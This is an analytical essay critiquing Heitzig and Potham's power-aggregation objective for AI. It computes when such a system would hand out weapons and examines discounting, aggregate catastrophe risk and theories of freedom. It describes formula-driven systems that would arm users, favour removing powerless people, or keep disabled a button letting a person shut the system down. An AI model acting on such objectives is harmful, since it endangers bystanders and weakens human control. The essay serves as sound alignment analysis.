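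The harm from this weakness against ordinary weapons adds up across users. Suppose a thousand users each have a different potential victim and a 5% chance of firing. Each user is below the threshold, so the system would do best to arm them all, even though fifty deaths would be expected. Its score would still rise, because the total shortfall would fall from 250 to about 231. The calculation is correct, since the thousand users' small gains outweigh the fifty victims' complete losses.

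The thresholds are also not strict cutoffs, because Heitzig and Potham's system chooses its actions probabilistically. In the experiment in their 2025 paper, the setting that controls how closely the system follows its score ended at 5. At that setting, an assistant that could only supply the weapon or refuse, and that estimated a 20% chance of an attack, would still supply it about one time in seven.

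### Who gets the weapon, and who is at risk?

Inequality aversion makes the system arm weak users more readily than strong ones. The weaker a user is, the more one extra bit reduces their shortfall, and the more risk to others the formula allows. The thresholds below again assume a weapon that adds 1 bit and one victim who starts with 3 bits.

| User's power before getting the weapon | Highest acceptable chance of use, ξ = 1 | Highest acceptable chance of use, ξ = 2 |
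|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 57% | 76% |
| 1 bit | 29% | 19% |
| 3 bits | 7.1% | 1.2% |
| 6 bits | 0.9% | 0.02% |

Someone with no control over anything would get the weapon even if they were more likely than not to kill with it. Raising ξ makes the rule stricter for most users but looser for this one. Some people would defend that result when the potential victim caused the user's helplessness, as with a captive and a kidnapper. The formula treats that case the same as one in which the victim is a stranger, because Anonymity rules out any distinction based on who the people are or how they got their power.

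The table also suggests a defense of the approach. If the system could instead give the powerless user something harmless, such as control over a door, it would do so, since the gain would be the same and the risk would be zero. Each harmless option the user gains makes the weapon less valuable. If the user and the bystander had 10 bits each instead of 3, the threshold with ξ at 1 would be 1 in 2,046. Most real people can bring about far more than eight outcomes, so 7% may greatly overstate the risk of death that the system would accept on their behalf. Nobody has produced the list of goals needed to check this for real people.

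That defense works only for harm that takes away everything the victim has. Suppose the user gains matches, and a fire would take 1 bit of power from the neighbor, or half of their options. If the two start with equal power, the assistant would hand over the matches as long as the chance of arson was below 50% with ξ at 1, or below 25% with ξ at 2. These thresholds are the same whether the two people each have 3 bits or 30. Making everyone more powerful doesn't help, because the neighbor's loss then counts for less, along with the user's gain.

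Heitzig and Potham's prediction about self-harm and harm to others also fails in this simple case. Suppose the two people again have 3 bits each, and the user could receive a device that adds 1 bit but, if used, would leave the user rather than the bystander with 0 bits. The threshold is 1/15, slightly stricter than the 1/14 for the weapon, because a user who harms themselves also loses the extra bit. If firing the weapon uses it up, so that the user goes back to 3 bits, both thresholds are 1/15. The formula treats the two kinds of harm almost identically when there is one victim and the chance of use is the same. The prediction is correct when there are two or more victims.

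Inequality aversion also fails to give the weakest victims the most protection. If the bystander starts with 1 bit instead of 3, the threshold for the weapon rises from 1/14 to 1/8. Each bit a weak person loses counts for more, but a weak person has fewer bits to lose, so dropping to zero has a smaller total effect. A bystander who already has 0 bits can lose nothing that the formula counts, so the system would supply the weapon no matter how likely the user was to fire it.

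The system could also reduce inequality by arming the bystander. If both people have 4 bits and neither attacks, P is 3 bits, compared with 2.4 if only one has a weapon and 2 if neither does. The formula penalizes unequal power, but dangerous power that everyone shares equally raises P until somebody is likely enough to use it.

No experiment has tested these cases. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham trained a simulated robot on a small grid with a locked door. In all five runs, the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way without knowing where the person wanted to go. But only one person was on the grid, so the robot never had to weigh one person's power against another's. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find failures in the approach, and for tests with real people in large, safety-critical settings.

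### Do the dead still count?

All these thresholds assume that someone who dies remains in the sum with 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham's formulas cover a fixed set of people and include no rule for death. The closest case is in the 2025 paper, where a person can take a pill that causes a permanent coma. That person can then attain only one goal, staying alive, and so has 0 bits but remains in the sum.

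If the designer instead drops the dead from the sum, killing the bystander doubles the score. Before the attack, the user and the bystander have 3 bits each, and P is 2 bits. Afterwards, only the user is counted, with 4 bits, so P is 4 bits. An assistant using this version would supply the weapon whatever the chance that it would be used, and would prefer the user who was most likely to fire.

The Disempowerment Focus axiom explains why. Someone with unlimited power has a shortfall of zero, so adding that person leaves P unchanged. A person missing from the sum also adds zero, so P is the same whether a victim disappears or becomes all-powerful.

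Removing the people with the least power would raise the score most. If ten people have 3 bits each and an eleventh has none, the total shortfall is 2.25. Raising the eleventh person to 3 bits would reduce it to 1.375, while dropping that person from the sum would reduce it to 1.25. A formula meant to protect the powerless would score getting rid of them higher than giving them as much power as everyone else.

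Using the average shortfall instead of the total doesn't solve this. In the weapon example, the score would still rise from 3 bits to 4 when the armed user killed the bystander. The change would also break the Disempowerment Focus axiom, because adding an all-powerful person would improve the average.

Keeping the dead in the sum at 0 bits is a simple change that prevents these results. Births would still lower the score, because every new person has some shortfall. If a third person with 3 bits joins the first two, P drops from 2 bits to about 1.4, although nobody has lost anything. Heitzig and Potham expect questions of population ethics, and of who counts as human, to come up when the approach covers very large groups.

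The designer also has to decide to assign 0 bits to the dead, because the formula does not guarantee it. A person's capability for a goal does not depend on who brings the goal about. Suppose the dead bystander's list contained eight goals, and other people's actions still gave each goal a capability of 0.5. With the exponent ζ at 2, the bystander would have 1 bit of power after death, and the threshold for supplying the weapon would rise from 1/14 to 1/6. To prevent this, the designer would have to specify that a person's goals stop counting when that person dies.

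## Does looking far enough ahead remove the problem?

Looking further ahead gives a system more reason to withhold a weapon, but it does not remove the problem. The system must also predict who will use the weapon, account for how many people have one, and give enough weight to later losses.

The thresholds worked out so far cover a single period, in which a weapon's benefit and its damage arrive together. Defenders of empowerment can reply that this is far too short. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* points out that someone about to die has almost no empowerment, because death ends every later choice. A system that plans over decades would compare the extra bit of empowerment from a weapon with all the years of choices it might end. Even an assistant devoted to one user would have some reason to be cautious, since a user who burns down the neighbor's house may go to prison, and a user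 who releases a virus may catch it. If the system also counts everyone else's empowerment and has a good model of the world, it seems to need no separate rule against harm, because ruin is the largest possible loss of empowerment and the system will withhold whatever leads to it.

### An argument about fences and bombs

Cannell, who works on AI alignment and has a startup that runs a market for computing power, defended this reply in an exchange on the forum LessWrong. A commenter had objected that using power badly can lead to death, maiming or torture. The commenter said people accept many restrictions for safety, such as fences beside stairs, limits on the sale of dangerous drugs, and electrical sockets that cover live wires. Those mainly protect people from themselves, but the commenter also supported limits on weapon sales to prevent harm to others, and considered it "absolutely terrible"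 for an AI to explain an easy way to make a nuclear bomb at home.

Cannell answered that these were all trade-offs within empowerment. A fence takes away the option of jumping down the stairs, but death or disability would take away far more options. Committing in advance to avoid an addictive drug can also increase a person's empowerment, because addiction reduces it so much. On this view, the commenter's mistake was calculating empowerment over too short a period.

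Cannell analyzed the fence example and applied the same reasoning to drugs and electrical sockets, but did not analyze the bomb example. In the first three cases, the person who gains the option is also the one who gets hurt, so looking further ahead in that person's life is enough to show the loss. It is not enough for the bomb, because most of the people a bomb would kill are not the person who builds it.

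The commenter also doubted that a system could recognize the household dangers without a model of human irrationality, since perfectly rational people would not need the fence. The commenter argued that modeling irrationality is most of the difficulty of making AI safe. Cannell disagreed, using the example of a child who doesn't understand what the fence is for. Cannell argued that the system should put up the fence because its own, better model of the world predicts the fall.

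That is a good answer for the child, who doesn't want to fall. But someone who builds a bomb to kill people already knows what it does. A system with a better model of the world can correct a user's mistakes but not their intentions, so it has to predict those intentions.

Cannell also argued more broadly that an AI that empowered humanity as a whole, and not just a small group, would leave people in much the same position as if they had advanced without AI. They might make mistakes with their new power, but in this view anyone who finds that prospect terrible is really objecting to human progress. The comparison is reasonable for medicine or education but much weaker for nuclear weapons, because after all the progress so far only a few governments have them, and teaching everyone to build one would change that.

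### Predicting what people will do

A weapon leads to ruin only if somebody uses it, so whether looking ahead helps depends on how likely the system predicts that use to be. Heitzig and Potham's system does not estimate people's actual goals, so it averages the behavior it predicts under every goal on the list.

In the earlier weapon example, the user could bring about eight outcomes without the weapon and 16 with it, because each of the eight could then occur with the bystander either alive or dead. If each outcome is one goal on the list and all goals count equally, half of the goals require the bystander's death. The forecast is therefore a 50% chance of an attack, whoever the user is.

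That is far above the limit of 1 in 14, so the system refuses, which counts in favor of the approach. Taken literally, Heitzig and Potham's averaging produces a system that treats every user as suspect and would give the weapon only to a user with no power at all.

Unfortunately, the system would treat a request for a kitchen knife the same way. Suppose the user again has eight options and the knife adds one lethal goal. Under the same assumptions, the system supplies the knife only if it also adds more than six harmless goals. The system may therefore supply the knife if its designer lists slicing bread, peeling carrots and chopping onions as separate goals, but it will refuse if the designer lists only "prepare a meal", even though the user and the danger are the same.

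Heitzig and Potham suggest making every possible state of the world a goal, which avoids a separate list of goals. The forecast then depends on how finely the model divides the world into states, which the designer still has to choose. They warn that errors in training the model, setting its level of detail or choosing the goals could produce "wishful thinking", particularly about human behavior.

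The forecast also treats quick and slow attacks differently. The equations in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper average over the user's possible goals again at every step, as if the user picked a new goal each time. That may be adequate for matches, which take one step to use. But suppose making a virus takes ten steps, and a person would take each step only while pursuing one of the 10% of goals that involve the virus. The forecast chance of finishing in ten steps is then 1 in 10 billion. Even if unfinished work is saved, the forecast time to completion is about 100 steps on average.

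A determined person would finish in ten steps. The system accounts for this when it calculates the user's own power, because it holds the user's goal fixed throughout. It therefore treats the user as fully able to make a virus while predicting that the user will hardly ever complete one. People do change their minds, as Heitzig and Potham stress, but those who carry out long and dangerous projects stick to their goal.

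A more realistic model of behavior would include the norm against murder, which most people obey. Heitzig and Potham sketch a model in which people act partly by deliberately pursuing a goal and partly from habits that reflect social norms. Such habits lower the predicted probability of an attack, but they also reduce the power that the weapon adds, because a person who wouldn't fire it even if they wanted someone dead can't use it to achieve that goal. In the example with 16 goals, the system would refuse no matter how strong the norm was.

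Designers could instead replace the average with evidence about what people do, such as crime records or a user's own history. This would be far more accurate for most users, and the objective still wouldn't have to depend on whether anyone got what they wanted. But the system would then have to estimate people's actual intentions, which Heitzig and Potham deliberately left out. It would also supply weapons more often. If a typical user has a one in a million chance of attacking, the accurate forecast is far below 1 in 14, and the system supplies a weapon it would have withheld using the average.

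### A small chance, many times over

A risk that is negligible for one person can be close to certain for a population. If each of N people independently has a chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each holder of a weapon has an independent one-in-a-million chance of using it, the chance that at least one of them does is 0.1% with a thousand holders, 63% with a million, and more than 99.99% with ten million.

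An assistant that serves one user takes into account only the one-in-a-million risk from that user. Suppose that a catastrophe would leave everyone with 0 bits, and that each assistant can raise its own user from 3 bits to 4 by supplying the weapon. Supplying it gives the user a third more power and lowers the chance that everyone survives the year by at most one in a million, so every assistant supplies it. With a million users armed, the chance of survival falls to about 37%, and each user can expect only about 1.5 bits at the end of the year (4 bits times 37%), compared with 3 if no assistant had supplied the weapon.

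Planning further ahead barely changes the assistant's choice. Over fifty years, the risk from one user's own weapon adds up to about 0.005%, which is still tiny compared with a one-third gain in power. Almost all the danger to that user comes from other people's weapons, which the assistant can't remove by refusing to help that user.

There are two ways to solve this problem. The assistant could count everyone. The threshold of 1/(14n) for n victims then falls to about 1 in 112 billion for eight billion people, and the assistant refuses. Alternatively, a single system could choose one rule for all its users by comparing a world in which a million people have the weapon with one in which nobody does. This second calculation is natural for a developer whose model serves millions of people.

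Both depend on estimating very small probabilities. At a rate of 1 in 112 billion per person per year, we would have to watch everyone alive for 14 years to expect a single attack, so no record of human behavior could confirm that a weapon was safe by this standard. Errors also add up across users, because every copy of the system makes the same mistake. If the system estimates a chance of one in a million when the true chance is one in 100,000, a thousand holders bring a 1% annual risk instead of 0.1%. The formula also assumes that holders act independently, but catastrophes will come in clusters if one attack inspires others.

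### Attack and defense

The number of people who could ever cause a catastrophe depends on how cheap and easy it becomes to cause one. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, uses the term "recipe for ruin" for a simple, inexpensive way for a person or small group with ordinary education and resources to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nielsen knew of no such recipe at the time but thought somebody would probably discover one if science continued under existing institutions.

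The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the possibility that such technologies exist the "vulnerable world hypothesis". Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, objects that this makes vulnerability sound either true or false, when it is a matter of degree and changes over time. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not have ended humanity. By 1960 they plausibly could, by using a sizable share of the world's resources. By 2026, Nielsen argues, bioengineering had plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of much smaller groups.

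Not everyone finds this convincing. Nielsen describes John Carmack as a thoughtful technologist who refused even to consider whether recipes for ruin might exist. Nielsen attributes the disagreement largely to training, saying that physicists and chemists have a better sense than economists of how much may be undiscovered in the physical world. Nielsen also admits to offering no detailed argument that such recipes exist, partly because publishing a convincing route to catastrophe would be dangerous. That is a good reason for the lack of public evidence, but it doesn't make the claim more likely to be true. The case against handing out weapons doesn't depend on the claim, because a method that kills a hundred thousand people is bad enough to justify withholding it.

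Hidden dangers are also a problem for a system that relies on its model of the world. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb that its designers expected to yield 6 megatons. As Nielsen recounts, it yielded 15, because one of the two forms of lithium in it reacted when they had believed it would be inert. Looking further ahead would not have helped them, since the reaction was missing from their model. A much more capable AI system would make fewer such mistakes, but it would also discover more dangerous possibilities, each a new option it could give someone.

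Whether a discovery leads to disaster depends on the balance between attack and defense, meaning how hard it is to cause damage compared with preventing it. Starting a destructive fire is easy, and the defense against fire is expensive but successful. According to Nielsen, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014. The protection came from better materials, building codes, and systems that detect and respond to fires, rather than from making matches safe.

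This suggests a more attractive plan for an empowering AI: give people the dangerous tool and protect everyone else from it. But a measure of empowerment counts the protection as a loss for anyone who could have done the damage. If the user already has matches, fireproofing the neighbor's house takes away the option of burning it down, so an assistant that counts only its user's empowerment would oppose the fireproofing. Even Heitzig and Potham's score, with ξ at 1, would be higher if the house stayed flammable, as long as the chance of arson was below 50%, the same limit as for handing over the matches. (This ignores accidental fires, which give the neighbor a much better reason to fireproof.) For a virus that could kill a million people, the score would be higher with a vaccine unless an attack was extremely unlikely.

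Defenses must also be very good when many people can attack. If a million people can attack and each has a one in a million chance of doing so in a given year, lowering the annual risk of a catastrophe from 63% to 0.1% means stopping 999 out of every 1,000 attacks. Nielsen points out that society-wide defenses develop only as fast as institutions act, while new threats can appear as fast as technology advances, so it matters whether the defense or the threat comes first. A pathogen that would devastate one population may not harm another that is already immune, and a missile shield is more useful if it is built before the missiles.

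Some attacks might be nearly impossible to defend against, regardless of the order in which technologies are developed. Nielsen's examples are a cheap recipe for making a large black hole on Earth, which is logically possible but implausible, and an easily made machine that copies itself without limit, which is more plausible. The only protection might be to stop anyone from developing the technology. An AI system that empowers people would then have to withhold knowledge from everyone, including the many people who would only use it well.

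### Losses that come late

Most planning systems discount later outcomes. If each year counts γ times as much as the year before, an outcome T years away has a weight of γ^T. With a discount of 5% a year (γ = 0.95), an outcome 50 years away counts for about 8% as much as the same outcome today.

Heitzig and Potham build this into their theory with an axiom called Impatience, which requires the long-term score to rise when a given amount of power comes earlier. γ must therefore be below 1, so their system can be very patient but never perfectly patient.

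Discounting can make a certain death acceptable to the system. Suppose the user and the bystander again have 3 bits each, and the device adds 1 bit to the user's power from now on but is certain to kill the bystander after T years, perhaps by slowly poisoning the water. With ξ, η and ρ all at 1, a certain death in T years counts the same as an immediate death with probability γ^T, so the system supplies the device if T is long enough that γ^T is below 1/14. With n victims, the limit is 1/(14n), as before.

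| Annual discount | Delay after which one certain death is acceptable | Delay after which eight billion are |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 years | 241 years |
| 5% | 51 years | 496 years |
| 1% | 263 years | 2,531 years |
| 0.1% | 2,638 years | about 25,400 years |

The last column assumes that the population would otherwise stay constant. At a 5% discount, the loss of everyone 500 years from now counts for less than one extra binary choice for one person now.

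Heitzig and Potham reply that their score is logarithmic, so a delay that reduces all of people's capabilities by the same proportion lowers every action's score by the same amount and leaves the system's choices unchanged. They conclude that the system still has a reason to avoid disempowering people in the far future. That reason may be too weak, because a weapon's benefit comes at once and its damage comes later. The delay therefore reduces only the weight of the damage, which changes the comparison between supplying the weapon and refusing.

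The date of an attack is usually uncertain. Suppose the user has the same small chance of firing the weapon each year, starting next year, and the bystander stays at 0 bits forever after an attack. The system supplies the weapon if the annual chance is below (1 − γ)/(13γ). That threshold is about 1 in 117 with a discount of 10% and about 1 in 1,290 with a discount of 1%. A lower discount makes the rule much stricter, but any constant annual chance makes an attack practically certain eventually.

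One of Heitzig and Potham's own examples works in a similar way. The system can enable a button that lets a person destroy it, permanently ending its help. It usually keeps the button disabled. But it enables the button if the chance that the person will press it in any one step is small enough compared with 1 − γ, because the button gives the person one more option.

If γ could equal 1, a system with no end date would refuse to supply any weapon with a constant chance of permanent damage, and would refuse kitchen knives for the same reason. That result depends on treating the victim's loss as endless, but a murder victim would have died eventually anyway. If the system instead counted the next fifty years equally and ignored everything after that, as if both people had fifty years to live, it would supply the weapon whenever the annual chance of use was below about 1 in 327. At that threshold,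 there is a 14% chance that the user kills the bystander within the fifty years. Looking far ahead therefore protects much better against the end of humanity than against an ordinary murder.

Looking far ahead also creates a problem in everyday life. In the comments on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a reader objects that an AI with this objective would favor people accumulating resources and never spending them. Cannell accepts that a long horizon favors saving over spending, and suggests that designers could adjust the AI's discount rate to match people's own. Cannell adds that adjusting it too far would break the link between empowerment and people's long-term goals. The adjustment would also shorten the delays in the table. An AI that discounts the future enough to let its user spend money on a vacation may give too little weight to the harm from a poison that takes fifty years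 to work.

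## Should the power to do wrong count as a gain at all?

In every calculation so far, the power to kill has counted as a gain for whoever receives it, and the question has been whether some loss outweighs that gain. Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether such a power should count as a gain. Some count every option a person has, including the terrible ones, because they want a measure of freedom that doesn't depend on anyone's values. Others hold that some options are worth nothing and that a few are bad to have. These views differ on the case of a man who gains an unstoppable means of killing his neighbor but never uses it.

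### How three axioms lead to counting

The economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990) wanted to rank menus of options by how much freedom they offer the person choosing. They started from three axioms, which Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, states in roughly this way:

- Any two menus with only one option offer equal freedom, whatever the options are.
- A menu with two options offers more freedom than a menu with just one of them.
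- Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing an option they share, doesn't change how they rank.

Pattanaik and Xu proved that the only way to satisfy all three conditions is to rank the freedom a menu offers by its number of options. They themselves call this principle naive.

Suppose one man can only mow his lawn, and another can only kill his neighbor. The first axiom implies that they are equally free. If both can also paint a fence, they are still equally free by the third axiom, and each is freer than someone who can only paint by the second. Repeating these steps shows that menus with the same number of options always offer equal freedom, and that a longer menu always offers more freedom than a shorter one.

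Foster looked for the axiom most responsible for the counting result. If the second axiom is relaxed, so that an extra option may leave freedom unchanged, the only alternative to counting is a ranking in which all menus tie. If the third is relaxed too, so that it covers adding options but not removing them, one can also count options up to some limit and ignore the rest. Killing still counts for as much as mowing in every version, because the first axiom treats all single options alike. Heitzig and Potham's Neutrality axiom has the same effect. When people are certain to attain any goal they can attain at all, Heitzig and Potham's measure ranks those people exactly as counting does.

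Foster considers the first axiom reasonable only when nothing is known about the options except their number. Once something is known about their quality, the axiom's defenders have to explain why a measure should ignore that information.

The framework also assumes that people choose from their own menus. Foster describes an exception in which a mortal enemy picks from someone's menu, so extra options can only hurt that person. This is a special case for a theory of individual choice, but it is close to the neighbor's position, because the weapon adds a possible outcome to the neighbor's life and the man decides whether it happens.

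### Who judges the quality of an option?

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected to measuring freedom by counting options, arguing that three awful options do not offer as much freedom as three excellent ones. His own approach concerns capabilities, meaning what people are actually able to do and be. Before Pattanaik and Xu's theorem, Sen had argued in his lecture *Freedom of Choice* (1987) that any total measure of capability needs weights, and that choosing them is "inescapably evaluational".

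The answer depends heavily on whose evaluation is used. Economists usually use the chooser's own preferences, and the simplest such method ranks a set of options by the one the chooser likes best. By this method, the weapon adds nothing to the freedom of a man who would never want to use it, but a lot to the freedom of a man who wants his neighbor dead more than anything else. The method therefore counts the weapon as the largest gain for the person least fit to have it.

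Considering both the quality and the number of options doesn't help much. Foster describes rankings that compare the best options first and use the number of options to break ties, and others that compare the number first and use the best options to break ties. In all of them an extra option adds some freedom, so even the peaceful man counts as slightly freer when he gets the weapon.

People also change their minds, so one method values an option if the person who has it might come to prefer it. Foster points out that the economist Kenneth Arrow's version of this method can reduce to simply counting options when every possible preference is equally likely. Goal-agnostic measures of empowerment assume nothing about which goals a person will have, which helps explain why they behave so much like counting. A theorist could exclude the wish to murder by considering only the preferences a reasonable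 person might have, but that works only because somebody has judged the wish unreasonable.

### The case for counting every option

In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), the philosopher Ian Carter defends a measure of freedom that doesn't depend on such judgments. He starts from ordinary political claims: that one society is freer than another, that people have a right to equal freedom, or that a government should increase freedom. These are all claims about amounts, so they make little sense unless it is possible to say how much freedom people have overall.

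Carter distinguishes two kinds of value a freedom can have. As Garnett, another philosopher, explains it, a freedom's *specific* value comes from the particular thing it allows, such as crossing the street or practicing a religion, while its *non-specific* value comes simply from its being a freedom. The earlier argument for owning a corkscrew with no bottle to open rests on non-specific value.

Another argument for neutrality is political. According to Garnett, liberal states need a neutral way to tell whether a policy has made a person's liberty worse. Carter, in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Freedom*, warns that comparing different people's freedom becomes very difficult if the measure depends on values. Suppose a devout citizen and an atheist agree on every fact about two countries but give different weights to the freedom to worship. They may then disagree about which country is freer,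 and the measure can't settle their disagreement.

On this view, the man with the weapon has become freer because he can now do something he couldn't do before, but that doesn't mean anyone should have given him the weapon. The freedom to kill the neighbor may have a little non-specific value, but its specific value is enormously negative. In *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, Cote (2021) similarly argues that the quality of a person's options affects how valuable their freedom is but not how much of it they have. Cote also believes that freedom is valuable in itself, so more of it is better if everything else stays equal, which is not the case when someone acquires a means of killing.

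Sen's lecture separates three questions: how much freedom a person has, how much that freedom contributes to the person's well-being, and how much it should count in judging a society or an action. Someone could consistently say that the weapon gives the man more freedom, but that this freedom does nothing for his well-being and should count for nothing in deciding whether to arm him.

Heitzig and Potham's system cannot separate measuring people's freedom from deciding what to give them, because it tends to choose whatever raises its score. Any freedom that adds to the score also gives the system a reason to provide it. Carter's argument is therefore good support for using a neutral count to describe how free people are, but much weaker support for using that count alone to decide what to give them.

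Sen's lecture includes an argument for valuing even options that a person never takes. A person who fasts and a person who is starving may eat equally little, but only the first has chosen to go without food, and that choice requires the opportunity to eat. By the same reasoning, only someone who could kill the neighbor can show restraint by not doing so. Sen doesn't apply the idea to violence, and it would be a poor reason to hand out weapons. The man can already show restraint by refraining from many other wrongs, and giving him the power to kill would put the neighbor at risk.

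### Freedoms that are trivial or bad

Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, agrees with Sen that capabilities are the right thing to compare, but rejects his description of freedom as a general good. The first of Nussbaum's two objections is that freedoms conflict. A business that is free to pollute limits other people's freedom to enjoy clean surroundings, and rich donors who are free to fund campaigns reduce the worth of everyone else's vote. Every freedom requires some constraint on other people, because a person is free to do something only if others can't interfere.

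The second objection is that freedoms differ in worth. Nussbaum considers the freedom to ride a motorcycle without a helmet trivial and the freedom to harass women at work bad. How much people would pay for a freedom doesn't show how important it is. Some motorcyclists might pay a lot to ride without a helmet, and many citizens would pay little for the right to vote, but only the right to vote is a matter of basic justice.

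At a public discussion in Bielefeld in 2001, Sen said that freedom is always good in itself, although people can use it badly. He compared it to male strength, which he considered good even though some men use it to beat women. Nussbaum answered that some freedoms have injustice built into their definition, such as the freedom to rape one's wife without penalty or an employer's freedom to discriminate by race. She argues that it is absurd to call these freedoms good in themselves and bad only in use.

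Sen and Nussbaum each chose examples that suit their argument. Sen's example, strength, is a general ability with many uses, most of them harmless, while Nussbaum's clearest examples are permissions to do one particular wrong. Sen's reply therefore works well for a kitchen knife, which can be used to make dinner or to stab someone, but badly for a device that can only kill one neighbor, because it has no good use to weigh against the bad one. Most of the tools that worry people fall somewhere in between, and counting the outcomes they make reachable does not tell them apart.

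Nussbaum concludes that a theory of justice needs a list of the capabilities that matter most. Her list of ten includes life, bodily health, practical reason, play, control over one's environment, and bodily integrity, which covers security against violent assault. On this view, the man with the weapon has gained nothing that justice requires anyone to provide. The neighbor has arguably lost that security already, because nobody could protect them from an attack.

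### Can Sen do without a list?

Sen's defenders can reply with his own definition of capabilities, which Foster reports as freedoms to achieve things that people value "and have reason to value". If nobody has reason to value killing an innocent neighbor, the power to do it is not a capability in this sense, and Sen does not have to call it good. This is a fair answer to Nussbaum's examples, but it is hard to reconcile with the comparison to male strength, and it still requires a difficult judgment about what people have reason to value.

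Another reply is that people should decide for themselves what goes on the list. Nussbaum suggests that Sen avoids endorsing one out of respect for democratic deliberation. In an essay reposted as *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2020), Sen asks whether a full list is necessary and how anyone could determine its contents across cultures with different values. He also considers treating human rights as rights to specific freedoms, which already requires some selection.

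The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* covers several attempts to fill the gap, including Ingrid Robeyns's method of drawing up lists for empirical research and Sabina Alkire's participatory approach. Elizabeth Anderson focuses on the capabilities of democratic citizens.

Nussbaum answers that some matters are too important to leave to cultural tradition. A country that denies girls an education is wrong even if its own public discussion supports the policy. Anyone who values pluralism also has to protect the freedoms of speech, religion and association that make it possible. Nussbaum still leaves a good deal of room for disagreement. The list is open to revision, and its entries are deliberately general so that each country can specify them differently. It also protects abilities without requiring people to use them, so the Amish can support the right to vote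 while believing they should not take part in politics themselves.

Both sides accept that somebody has to choose among freedoms. They disagree about whether philosophers or the public should choose, and about how firm the choice should be.

Heitzig and Potham try to avoid the choice. They say Sen's capability approach inspired their measure, but the measure also counts goals that nobody has reason to value. In this respect it is closer to Pattanaik and Xu's than to Sen's. They criticize London and Heidari's (2024) approach, which bases AI ethics on people's freedoms, for needing a list of fundamental capabilities. If that list resembled Nussbaum's, it would include the neighbor's safety and leave out the man's power to kill. A system that followed it would have a reason to refuse the weapon before making any forecast, but its designers would have to defend the list.

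### Rights that people can exercise together

In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), the philosopher Hillel Steiner argues on logical grounds that a set of rights is possible only if everyone could exercise all of them together. Two couples can't both have the right to use the same hall at noon on Saturday, because one of them would have to give way. Steiner avoids such conflicts by treating rights as property rights over particular things, places and times, beginning with each person's ownership of their own body.

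The man in the example can perhaps own the weapon, but he can't have a right to fire it at his neighbor, since the neighbor's body belongs to the neighbor. Giving him that right would immediately take one away from the neighbor, even if he never fired.

A weapon gives someone an ability rather than a right, but the idea of joint exercise still helps. Suppose the man can kill the neighbor tonight, and the neighbor can choose among eight ways to spend tomorrow. Each has a real ability, but they can't both exercise theirs. A total that gives full credit for both the man's ability to kill and the neighbor's eight plans adds up things that can't happen together.

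Steiner makes a similar claim about liberty in general, that its total amount in a society never changes, because whatever one person controls, others do not. This seems too strong, since a vaccine appears to free many people at nobody's expense. The claim is much more plausible for weapons.

But ordinary abilities conflict too. Two shoppers may each be able to buy the last loaf of bread, but they can't both buy it, and nobody thinks either does wrong by being able to. Steiner settles such conflicts by asking who owns what. A measure that includes only actions and outcomes has no information about ownership, so someone would have to add it.

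Risk creates another difficulty. Some philosophers hold that rights are absolute, so that no benefit can justify violating one. Cote argues that this position can't be extended to uncertain situations without undermining the reasons for holding it. For example, if even a tiny risk of killing someone violates that person's rights, nobody may drive. If a small enough risk is acceptable, somebody has to say how small, which is hard to do without weighing the risk against the benefits of driving. Cote prefers a more moderate view, in which rights have great but not unlimited weight.

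### Living at someone else's mercy

Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of the republican theory of freedom (named for the Roman republican tradition), would say that the neighbor has lost something whatever the risk. The standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave can do a great deal, but only for as long as the master allows it. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit calls this domination, one person's capacity to interfere arbitrarily in another's choices.

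Cote explains the idea behind the theory in terms of permission. If one person could easily stop another from doing anything, and with impunity, the other person acts only with the first one's implicit permission. The neighbor in the example therefore becomes less free on the day the man gets the weapon, even though the man has good character and the neighbor doesn't know about the weapon. A threat, by contrast, gains the man nothing unless the neighbor knows about it.

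Defenders of a purely factual measure, such as Carter, reply that freedom depends on what other people will do, not on what they could do. If the man will never fire, nothing will prevent the neighbor from carrying out any plan. The neighbor may have good reason to feel afraid or humiliated, but on this view those harms are not losses of freedom. If there is some chance that the man will fire, the neighbor's freedom falls in proportion to that chance.

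Heitzig and Potham's formulas turn out to lie between these positions, because the forecast of the man's behavior also affects the neighbor's own capabilities. Suppose the neighbor has eight goals, each certain if the neighbor survives and impossible otherwise. If the predicted chance of being killed first is p, each capability falls from 1 to 1 − p. With ζ at 2 and ignoring delay, the neighbor's power is

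I = 3 + 2 log₂(1 − p)

If the forecast for this man is accurate, with p at 0, the neighbor keeps all 3 bits. But if averaging over the man's possible goals produces a 50% forecast, as in the earlier example, the neighbor drops to 1 bit as soon as the man is armed. This is close to Pettit's verdict, and for a similar reason, since the calculation ignores the man's goodwill. The earlier single-period thresholds left out this immediate loss, and including it would make them stricter. A fully republican measure would count only what the neighbor can achieve regardless of what the man wants, which is nothing in this example.

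The resemblance disappears if designers replace the average with good evidence about how people behave. Carter could accept that result, but Pettit could not.

An obvious objection to Pettit is that almost anyone with a car or a kitchen knife could kill almost anyone else, and it seems odd to say that every pedestrian is unfree. Republicans can answer that laws, witnesses and the prospect of prison prevent a stranger from killing with impunity. Cote makes this answer a matter of degree by measuring how much the world would have to change before a person lost an option. Many things would have to go differently for the stranger to get away with murder, whereas the man with the unstoppable weapon would only have to change his mind to kill his neighbor. The neighbor is somewhat better protected if the police would certainly catch the man afterward.

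Republican theory also treats arming both sides differently. Heitzig and Potham's score rose when both people had a weapon and neither was likely to use it. On the republican view, giving the neighbor an identical weapon may leave each person at the other's mercy, when before only the neighbor was. Fear of retaliation might restrain both, but only if each could still strike back after being attacked.

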